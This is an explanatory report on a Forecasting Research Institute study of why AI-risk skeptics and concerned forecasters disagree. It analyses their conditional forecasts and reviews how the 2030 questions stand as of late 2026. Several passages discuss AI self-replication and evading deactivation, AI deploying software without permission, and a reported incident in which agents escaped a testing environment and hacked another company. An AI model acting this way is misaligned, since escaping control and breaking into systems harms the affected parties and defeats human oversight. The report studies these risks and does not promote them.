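A person at 25% has far more room to change their forecast. They could, without contradiction, expect a 75% chance of falling to 1%, provided they also expected a 25% chance of rising to 97%. The highest possible VOI is therefore about 70 times as large at 25% as at 0.1%.

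This rule limits what skeptics can expect to happen to their forecasts, but they can still react strongly to a surprise. A skeptic with a forecast of 0.1% who gives METR's finding a 1% chance could raise that forecast to as much as 10% if the finding came true.

The rule also can't explain why the groups named different questions. The typical skeptic's best question was worth 9.53% of the maximum, compared with 5.29% for the typical concerned participant's, so by that measure the skeptics were no less open to evidence.

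### How strong a sign would self-replicating AI be?

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence separately from the forecast someone starts with. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if none is. Multiplying a forecaster's odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(C|U) ÷ P(C|not U)

FRI did not ask participants for these two probabilities, but they follow from the forecasts participants gave. If C is a yes on the replication question and U is a catastrophe, then P(C|U) = P(C) × P(U|C) ÷ P(U). With the skeptics' medians, the chance of a yes if a catastrophe is coming is 1% × 1% ÷ 0.1%, or 10%. If no catastrophe is coming, the chance of a yes is about 1%, so the ratio is about 10. This is only an illustration, because the three medians may come from different people. The table adds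 figures for individuals.

| | Forecast now | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Chance of yes if catastrophe is coming | Chance of yes if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' medians | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Kim (skeptic) | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% | 25% | 0.1% | 263 |
| Gus (skeptic) | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 35% | 3.3% | 10 |
| Flint (skeptic) | 1.1% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1% | 1.2 |
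| Blake (skeptic) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 16.5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 42% | 28% | 1.5 |
| Riley (concerned) | 30% | 55% | 35% | 64% | 51% | 1.3 |

People who already expect AI to develop dangerous abilities learn little when it does, so Gus would treat the finding as much stronger evidence than Yael would, though Gus would still end up far less worried. A ratio of 10 would raise Yael's forecast from 22.9% to about 75%, but Yael can't consistently use a ratio that high. Yael sees a 28% chance of the finding even if no catastrophe is coming, which caps the ratio at about 3.5.

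A "no" would hardly reassure a skeptic with the median figures, whose forecast would fall only from 0.1% to 0.09%. Even if AI is going to cause a catastrophe by 2100, this skeptic sees only a 10% chance that testers will reach such a conclusion by 2030, so 90% of the risk lies in futures where they don't. That low estimate makes sense for people who expect any danger to come late in the century or after it.

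A skeptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 300 to move from 0.1% to Yael's 22.9%. Two independent findings with a ratio of 10 each would bring the skeptic's forecast to 9%, and a third would bring it to 50%. But truly independent findings may be rare.

The skeptics' individual figures also vary widely. Blake and Flint would treat the finding as weaker evidence than Yael would, while Kim would treat it as extremely strong evidence. Kim's ratio depends on very small probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely, but it differs from Blake's by too much for rounding alone to explain. Kim and Gus disagree with Yael mostly about the starting forecast, while Blake and Flint also doubt that the finding would mean much.

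### Which part of history is the right guide?

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason consistently can't knowingly disagree if they start from the same prior, meaning the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence. The theorem assumes that each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. FRI's participants discussed their forecasts for eight weeks and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. Rosenberg and colleagues think that the groups had different priors and that reading each other's comments gave them little new evidence about what AI will do.

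The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. For instance, large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

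Both patterns are real, so the dispute is about which past cases resemble AI. Forecasters call a set of such cases a reference class. Wesley, in the concerned group, argued that nobody should start out extremely confident, because different reference classes lead to different priors.

The arithmetic partly supports Wesley. If the comparison with displaced species implies a 50% risk, then a forecaster who thinks it even 1% likely to be the right comparison must put the total risk at 0.5% or more. A forecaster whose total is 0.1% can give the comparison at most a 0.2% chance of being right. A skeptic can still reply that even the right comparison implies much less than 50%, because people are designing AI, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans developed.

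New facts about history can change a prior. Yael had overestimated how deadly early humans were to related species, and learning this lowered Yael's forecast from 22.9% to 17.5%. That 5.4-point drop is larger than the 3.5-point drop Yael expected if the replication question resolved no, meaning that several years had passed without a finding of self-replicating AI.

The participants' comments leave little doubt that the groups preferred different historical comparisons, but they don't establish that those comparisons led to the forecasts. People may also choose comparisons that fit what they already believe.

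### How far can an argument go without a demonstration?

The skeptics gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. On a call with Wesley, Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis, such as mathematics. Blake's example of a failed theory was Y2K, the fear that computers would break down at the start of 2000. Gus concluded from discussing thought experiments at college that they deserve a lot of skepticism.

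Wesley thought the case for concern was short and simple. In Wesley's version, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction, and the evidence for them differs. One is misuse or accident, such as a terrorist using AI to make a new pathogen. Researchers have already demonstrated part of this route by using a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other is an AI that escapes human control and pursues its own goals. The argument for this route typically assumes very advanced AI that nobody has yet built. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative."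 She doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

The groups are furthest apart where the argument is most theoretical, as we would expect if standards of evidence explain much of the disagreement. Before rounding, the concerned group's median forecast for people using AI to cause extinction by 2100 was about 18 times the skeptics', and its median for AI intentionally causing extinction was 800 times theirs. This is only modest support for that explanation, because the same pattern would appear if the groups simply disagreed about how capable and independent AI will become.

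The explanation doesn't fit Blake, because a lack of demonstrations can't be the main reason for Blake's low forecast. METR's replication finding would be the kind of demonstration Blake said was missing, but it would raise Blake's forecast only from 0.20% to 0.22%. FRI also asked about a large AI model proving able to deceive human experts over a sustained period, and that too would raise the forecast only to 0.22%. The median skeptic, however, would respond much more strongly to the replication finding.

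How reasonable it is to wait for demonstrations depends partly on how much warning people will get. Ume, summarizing the skeptics' case, wrote that dangers will become apparent before they become critical. If so, the lack of a clear demonstration is good evidence that the danger is still far off. It is much weaker evidence if AI might improve very quickly or hide what it can do.

Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why the groups had different standards. They mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. FRI reported no personality tests. It had also recruited the skeptics from participants in an earlier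 months-long tournament, which may itself attract conscientious people.

### Does extinction or survival need more things to go right?

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other group was over how many steps it would take to reach extinction. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the view that extinction takes many steps "default-success" and the view that survival takes many steps "default-failure."

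A forecaster can check one kind of reasoning against the other, because the chances of extinction and survival must add up to 100%. The table shows what a forecast implies if extinction takes five steps, or if survival takes five precautions. Each figure is an average, given that the earlier steps or precautions have happened.

| Risk of extinction | Chance of each step toward extinction | Chance that each precaution succeeds |
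|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 99.98% |
| 25% | 76% | 94% |

A skeptic may find a 25% chance for each step toward extinction quite generous to the concerned group, yet hesitate to say that each precaution is 99.98% certain to work. A concerned participant may find a 94% chance that each precaution works optimistic, yet be less comfortable giving each step toward extinction a 76% chance. The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary, because one can divide the same story into three or ten. Adding steps without raising the chance of each one lowers the estimated risk for no good reason.

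One skeptic did work through someone else's list, a series of questions from Joseph Carlsmith, who has written about whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The result was about a hundredth of the skeptic's forecast, which was then 0.2%. The skeptic lowered the forecast only to 0.1%, about 50 times the calculated figure, after "hedging up" because the date was so far away, among other reasons. So even a forecaster whose own calculation gave a tiny risk did not fully trust a long chain of multiplied probabilities.

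Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (also published as *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*), recommends that people who disagree forecast the questions on each other's lists, whereas FRI asked everyone the same questions. Molly thinks people often disagree because they use different "primitives," the basic concepts from which they build their view of a subject. One person might think in terms of how competent institutions are in general, and expect a government that handles one crisis badly to handle the next one badly too. Another might judge each crisis separately. So two questions can overlap for one person and not for another.

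If Blake and Teshi each made forecasts on the other's list, they could find out whether they disagree about particular probabilities or about how the steps are connected. FRI's data can't show which, because participants considered each possible crux separately.

### Whose change of mind counts?

For each group, the most valuable question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants may want to agree with their peers, which psychologists call normative influence, or they may expect their peers to have a good reason for changing their minds, which is informational influence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. If superforecasters became much more worried by 2030, something surprising would probably have happened, and a skeptic could expect to find it convincing too.

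The forecasts give some support to this interpretation. If the median superforecaster reached 5%, the median skeptic would rise only to 1%, while someone who just wanted to match the group would go to 5%. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, a bigger proportional drop than the researchers' own. Riley, however, would go from 30% to exactly 15%, as someone who copied the researchers would.

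The question about superforecasters concerns those from the 2022 tournament, a group that includes nine of the 11 skeptics. For those nine, the question is partly about their own future opinions, which helps explain why they found it so informative.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of influence by asking participants to imagine that their peers had changed their minds because of evidence the participants had already seen and rejected. Someone who values peers only as a source of information would have little reason to change their own view. FRI hasn't run this test, though it lists separating the two influences as a goal for future work.

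Each group trusted the other much less than it trusted its own side. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts at all if those researchers became less worried. Gus explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they couldn't convince Gus now, their changing their minds later would not necessarily matter either, depending on their reasons. This is consistent, because someone who thinks a group reasons badly should not expect to learn much from its conclusions, even reassuring ones.

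As a result, news about the researchers would probably widen the gap. Riley and the skeptic Claire started about 30 points apart. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates. If the researchers didn't, Riley's forecast would rise to about 34% while Claire's would stay near zero. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the two should expect to end up about 33 points apart.

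Philosophers call two people "epistemic peers" on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at thinking about it. Some argue that people should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own, and others that people may keep their own conclusion if their original reasons were good. Both positions would allow most of FRI's participants to keep their conclusions, as long as they did not regard the other group as peers on this question.

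One skeptic did defer to others, doubling a forecast of about 0.01% because most people's forecasts were higher and crowds are often wise. But giving equal weight to a single person at 20% would have raised the forecast much more, to 10% with a simple average or about 0.5% with FRI's method of averaging the odds.

### Are they imagining the same event?

Many different events could produce the same answer to a forecasting question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned participant might picture an AI holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic might picture a minor incident that only technically meets the question's wording. Rosenberg and colleagues note that two such people could give very different conditional forecasts and still react the same way to the same actual event.

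The skeptic James pictured a mild version of the replication finding, in which AI might only barely have the three abilities, might never use them outside a test, and might do no harm with them. He also expected the finding to prompt more work on alignment and safeguards. Several other skeptics thought people would respond strongly to signs of danger, and Blake believed that the concerned group underestimated humanity's instinct for self-preservation. For someone who expects a strong response, a frightening event is partly good news because it would lead people to act against the danger.

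Some of the concerned group reasoned similarly. Zoe would be slightly less worried after the finding, because it would mean that testers were good enough to catch such behavior by 2030. Riley expected the finding to lead to better policy but also to mean that dangerous AI was closer, and wasn't sure which effect would be larger. Xander focused on the shorter timeline and would raise a forecast of 35% to 45%.

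In a simplified case, Blake and Yael would both double their forecasts after an alarming version of the finding and leave them unchanged after a trivial one. Blake's rise from 0.20% to 0.22% would then mean that Blake expects one yes in ten to be alarming, while Yael's rise from 22.9% to 30.5% would mean that Yael expects one in three. Yael would appear to take the evidence more seriously, even though both would react to each version in the same way.

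Nobody knows how much of the real disagreement comes from this, because FRI did not ask participants which version they had in mind. More precise wording would help, but it can't rule out every unexpected way a question could resolve yes. A better test would be to give everyone the same detailed account of one event, including what the AI did and how people responded, and then ask for a new forecast.

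## How have the questions and forecasts fared since 2023?

Nearly all of the 2023 collaboration's questions close at the start or end of 2030, so by December 2026 about half of the forecast period had passed. One question is close to resolving yes, because AI has played a central part in solving at least one of the famous mathematical problems on FRI's list. Neither group had expected such a result to change its view of the risk much.

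The table gives each group's median odds in 2023 for that question and nine others. The questions' wording is condensed from the full list in Rosenberg and colleagues.

| By 2030, will... | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| an AI system be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem? | 10% | 20% |
| an AI be able to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably? | 65% | 70% |
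| an AI, unasked, write AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploy it without permission? | 10% | 2% |
| the computing power needed for a record score on a major field's most common benchmark fall 100-fold within a month? | 15% | 2% |
| METR or a similar body conclude that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild? | 25% | 1% |
| developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost them at least $10 million, after it shows power-seeking behavior? | 30% | 5% |
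| an AI cause more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days? | 17% | 3% |
| yearly corporate investment in AI fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or less? | 12% | 5% |
| three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved? | 20% | 3% |
| the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% | 5% |

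The concerned group gave higher odds on eight of the ten questions. The exceptions are the questions on mathematics and coding, which only require AI to do well at tasks people give it.

### Famous mathematical problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, only one of which had been solved before 2026. Hilbert's problems are a list from 1900. For FRI's question, an AI is "responsible" for a solution if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that prompting it produced the key pieces. The AI can therefore qualify even if a mathematician took part in the work and nobody won a prize.

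The first candidate came on September 8, 2026, and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an unreleased internal system that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI had set the system on all six unsolved Millennium problems a week earlier and didn't expect it to solve any, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). As many as 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI then spent 17 hours verifying the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

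Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the result but called it controversial. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pioneer reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its system on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its public release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute is more relevant to who deserves credit than to FRI's question, since Buckmaster and Alpöge were also working with AI.

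A second problem emerged in October, when a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

The stronger candidate is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It is both a Millennium problem and one of Hilbert's problems. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me," he wrote, and supplied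 key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense." Claude's role fits FRI's definition of responsibility well.

The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than anyone could check by reading. Volunteers verified it within about a day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

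- **The statement is right.** The hypothesis already had a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same result.
- **The code proves the right theorem.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with Mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
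- **The proof is valid.** Several separate checking programs accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the teams had yet confirmed that the code states the real problem. The Lean community's certificate now confirms that it does for the Riemann Hypothesis. That leaves a second result Alpöge released the same day, a 79-page paper with Buckmaster. They claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force, whereas OpenAI's proof involves one. Their argument depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

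OpenAI also claims progress on a third Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory of subatomic forces. On November 10, five outside physicists accepted that one of its models had given the theory a rigorous mathematical foundation, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But this is only the first half of the problem, so it would not count as a solution.

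The mathematics question is therefore nearly met, and only the panel's ruling remains. The Clay Institute will take longer because it waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize, a delay that FRI's question does not have. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on the day of Alpöge's announcement.

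Other forecasters had not expected a solution so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened within a year of the paper's publication.

In 2023, the median concerned participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20% if AI solved one of these problems and about 24% if it didn't. The median skeptic's figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. If they still hold those views, the most impressive result on FRI's list should have barely changed their forecasts for 2100.

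### Coding and AI research

The mathematical proofs are also evidence about coding. The Lean version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is about a million lines long, a hundred times the threshold in FRI's question, and five physicists were satisfied with it.

But proofs are an unusually favorable case. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can make thousands of mistakes and keep only what passes. Most software has no such complete test, because nobody has written down in a formal language everything it should do. Code can also be free of logical errors and still differ from what people think it does, as in the mismatch that Hansen's team found.

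The question also requires AI to write such code reliably. METR's tests suggest that AI could not yet do so across ordinary software tasks in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This means it would fail about one in five tasks that take a skilled person that long. The coding question is still open on this evidence, though AI is much closer than it was in 2023.

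The question about AI writing AI can resolve yes only if the AI acts unasked and without permission. An AI that does most of a company's research on its developers' instructions would not count, so AI could transform AI research and the question could still resolve no. Concerned forecasters expect automating research under human instruction to speed up progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey of its panel on that kind of automation.

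The efficiency question also sets a very high bar. Xander estimated in 2023 that efficiency improves tenfold every two years. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes four years, but FRI's question requires one within a month. A yes looks unlikely unless progress suddenly speeds up. The wording leaves some room for argument, though. If one company set a record using an extravagant amount of computing and another matched it with far less a few weeks later, people might disagree about whether the amount "required" had really fallen.

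### Self-replication and power-seeking

The replication question resolves to yes only if METR or a similar body concludes that AI has all three abilities. The first ability only requires the AI to devise detailed, workable plans for copying itself, which is less demanding than the name "replication" suggests.

The third ability, evading deactivation, is the least clearly defined. It might only require an AI to run several copies of itself, so that shutting down one doesn't stop the others, or it might require the AI to break into well-guarded computing centers and keep running there. The second is far harder, especially for a large model that needs specialized hardware. The testers would decide which is enough.

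The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported that models' success rate on the component tasks of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It doubts that models would succeed in the real world. One reason for doubt is that a model must complete all the steps in a row. If replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would succeed only about 8% of the time. The model would also have to deal with people trying to stop it.

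In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An AI would have to escape controlled environments to survive in the wild, and it could acquire resources by gaining access to another company's computers. But escaping doesn't show that an AI can copy itself or resist being shut down, and the replication question depends on a testing body's conclusion about all three abilities. That question is still open, though the skeptics' 1% looks much harder to defend than it did in 2023.

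The same incident comes closer to satisfying the question about disabling an AI. FRI's list of power-seeking behaviors includes hacking that an AI carries out on its own, so the agents' behavior probably qualifies. For the question to be met, the developers must then try to disable or destroy the system itself. Stopping one group of agents while keeping the model they run on might not count, because the $10 million was presumably spent on developing the model. Rosenberg and colleagues' wording doesn't settle this, so the incident alone doesn't justify calling the question met.

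### Disasters and investment

A break-in at one company falls far short of the threshold in the "warning shot" question, which is more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a related question in May and June 2026 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050.

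Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, was as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

These forecasts can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because the threshold for deaths is 200 times lower and the threshold for damage is ten times higher. They show that superforecasters are not generally dismissive of harm from AI, since they considered this event slightly more likely than the experts did. The skeptics' doubts in 2023 were about harm on a far larger scale.

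A collapse in investment would have reassured the skeptics most. OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem alone used millions of dollars' worth of computing, which does not suggest that the industry is running out of money. However, the question measures total spending worldwide, and one company's spending is a poor guide to that.

### Whether their peers have changed their minds

Nobody can answer the skeptics' most valuable question before 2030, because it depends on a survey that year of superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. The concerned group's most valuable question could resolve earlier, if any three of the five alignment researchers announce that their estimates have halved. But a researcher could become much less worried without publishing a number.

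FRI's panel offers some indirect evidence about superforecasters. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking of technologies that the statistician Nate Silver devised. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. Across both groups, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

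Forecasters can come to expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be more dangerous. A superforecaster could move from level 7 to level 9 and also become more hopeful. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

### How accurate were the 2022 forecasts?

The 2022 tournament provides a better test of forecasting skill. Of the 38 questions the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has scored, four concerned how well AI would perform in mathematics, on a broad multiple-choice exam and in reading long texts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

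| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results favor the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the ratios in the four rows. Multiplying them assumes the results are independent, but all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong.

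The experts also expected rapid change in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured only 10,000. In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, whether or not it happened.

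The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The skeptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly is therefore a good one for many subjects, but it may fail for AI.

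FRI also checked whether more accurate short-run forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support trusting the skeptics on the grounds that better forecasters see less danger, nor do they support the opposite argument for the concerned group. A forecaster could be right about exam scores in 2025 and still be wrong about whether AI will want to harm people in 2080.

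More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What does FRI's panel expect now?

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did, at least on FRI's panel. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI defined AGI as a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

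On METR's software tests, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups expected the record to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview nearly reached that in May, while FRI was still collecting answers.

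This makes expecting slow progress a less convincing explanation for low estimates of risk among superforecasters in general. If they now expect AGI about as soon as experts do, any large disagreement about catastrophe must come mostly from what they think would happen afterward. It doesn't show that the experts and superforecasters of 2022 have converged, because the panel includes different people, and its experts include economists and policy researchers who may know less about AI than the specialists in the tournament.

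### Has either group changed its estimate of catastrophe?

Nobody seems to know how the questions and forecasts have fared. FRI does not appear to have asked the 22 participants for a new forecast since the 2023 collaboration, and no other repeat of the measurement has been found.

The closest recent figures come from the panel's survey of May and June 2026. FRI asked for the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, the same scale of disaster as in the 2022 tournament. It described a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

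| AI causes a catastrophe by | AI experts, 2022 | Panel experts, 2026: slow progress | Panel experts, 2026: rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's forecast for 2100 is slightly lower than the AI experts' overall forecast in 2022. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel draws on a wider range of professions and its members did not spend four months debating existential risk. The figures are more useful for comparing slow and rapid progress, since the same people forecast both. Their estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

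Panelists on both sides thought faster progress was riskier because it would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

FRI's summary of the survey doesn't include the superforecasters' estimates of this risk, so it doesn't show whether their view of catastrophe has changed along with their view of AI's importance. The 2030 survey of the tournament's superforecasters would show whether it has, and could include nine of the 11 skeptics. FRI has no comparable question that would produce new forecasts from the concerned group.

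## Do the findings hold beyond the 22 participants?

FRI designed the 2023 collaboration to explain a disagreement, so it recruited people who disagreed strongly. Other participants might have named other cruxes. A second FRI study, which used interviews to find informative questions, is a partial check on this. A survey of more than 1,500 AI researchers gives a better idea of how common each group's view is.

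### Weaknesses of the 2023 collaboration

Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and most of the concerned group did research on AI risk or related subjects, so FRI can't tell whether the groups named different questions because of their views on AI or their training. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in the interview study, where every superforecaster was skeptical and every expert was more worried. A better design would add worried superforecasters, such as Peter McCluskey, and skeptical AI researchers.

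The concerned group also came largely from one social network, because recruitment began with referrals from the project's funder. People who read each other's work and talk to each other may share the same cruxes, so these 11 participants can't represent everyone who worries about AI.

Participants also made most of their forecasts hastily, and they often changed their answers when they had more time. Very small probabilities are also hard to judge, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. A skeptic who confuses the two is wrong by a factor of ten.

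Conditional forecasts are even harder. McCaslin and colleagues know of little evidence that people make them accurately. Their forecasters often gave inconsistent answers at first. The survey software flagged these and prompted the forecasters to revise them, but the revised answers could be consistent and still wrong.

Researchers also don't know how quickly accuracy declines over many decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who worked on the interview study, had earlier found with colleagues that experts beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of questions even 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than at two years. A forecast made in 2023 for 2100 spans about three times as many years as the 25-year forecasts.

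### The conditional trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI tested conditional trees, a more systematic way to find cruxes. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches according to whether each of a series of events happens. Each branch ends with the probability of the outcome being forecast, which in this study was AI reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. They then usually described a plausible path toward it, with stronger warning signs at each of three successive dates, and gave a new estimate of the risk for each sign. FRI asked for signs with at least a 10% chance of appearing, but let interviewees assume that the earlier ones had appeared. It promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the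 most valuable questions.

FRI's staff turned the results into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the concerned experts well guessed which questions those experts would value. FRI then chose 11 questions for a longer survey and added two popular ones from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. FRI asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes per question. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random. A later survey for the superforecasters included two more interview questions and eight more popular ones.

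The table lists the most informative interview questions, with each group's average percent of maximum. Four to eight people rated each question.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, are AI systems keeping many people from their money, voting, traveling, the internet, or certain housing or jobs? | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Does revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, double every two years before 2030? | 1.68% | 0.64% |
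| By 2030, do experts think that pathogens able to cause extinction are possible and will soon be practical and fairly cheap to make? | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2050, has AI killed more than a million people without anyone intending it, and has the world failed to make a repeat less likely? | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2050, have developers tried to disable an expensive AI because it sought power? | 1.59% | 3.00% |
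| By 2070, is spending on AI computing high while experts find alignment very difficult and politicians pay too little attention to safety? | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, is there still no AI that is both generally capable and aligned? | 0.37% | 14.71% |

For questions resolving in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about one time in 40 (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was 11, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = .10).

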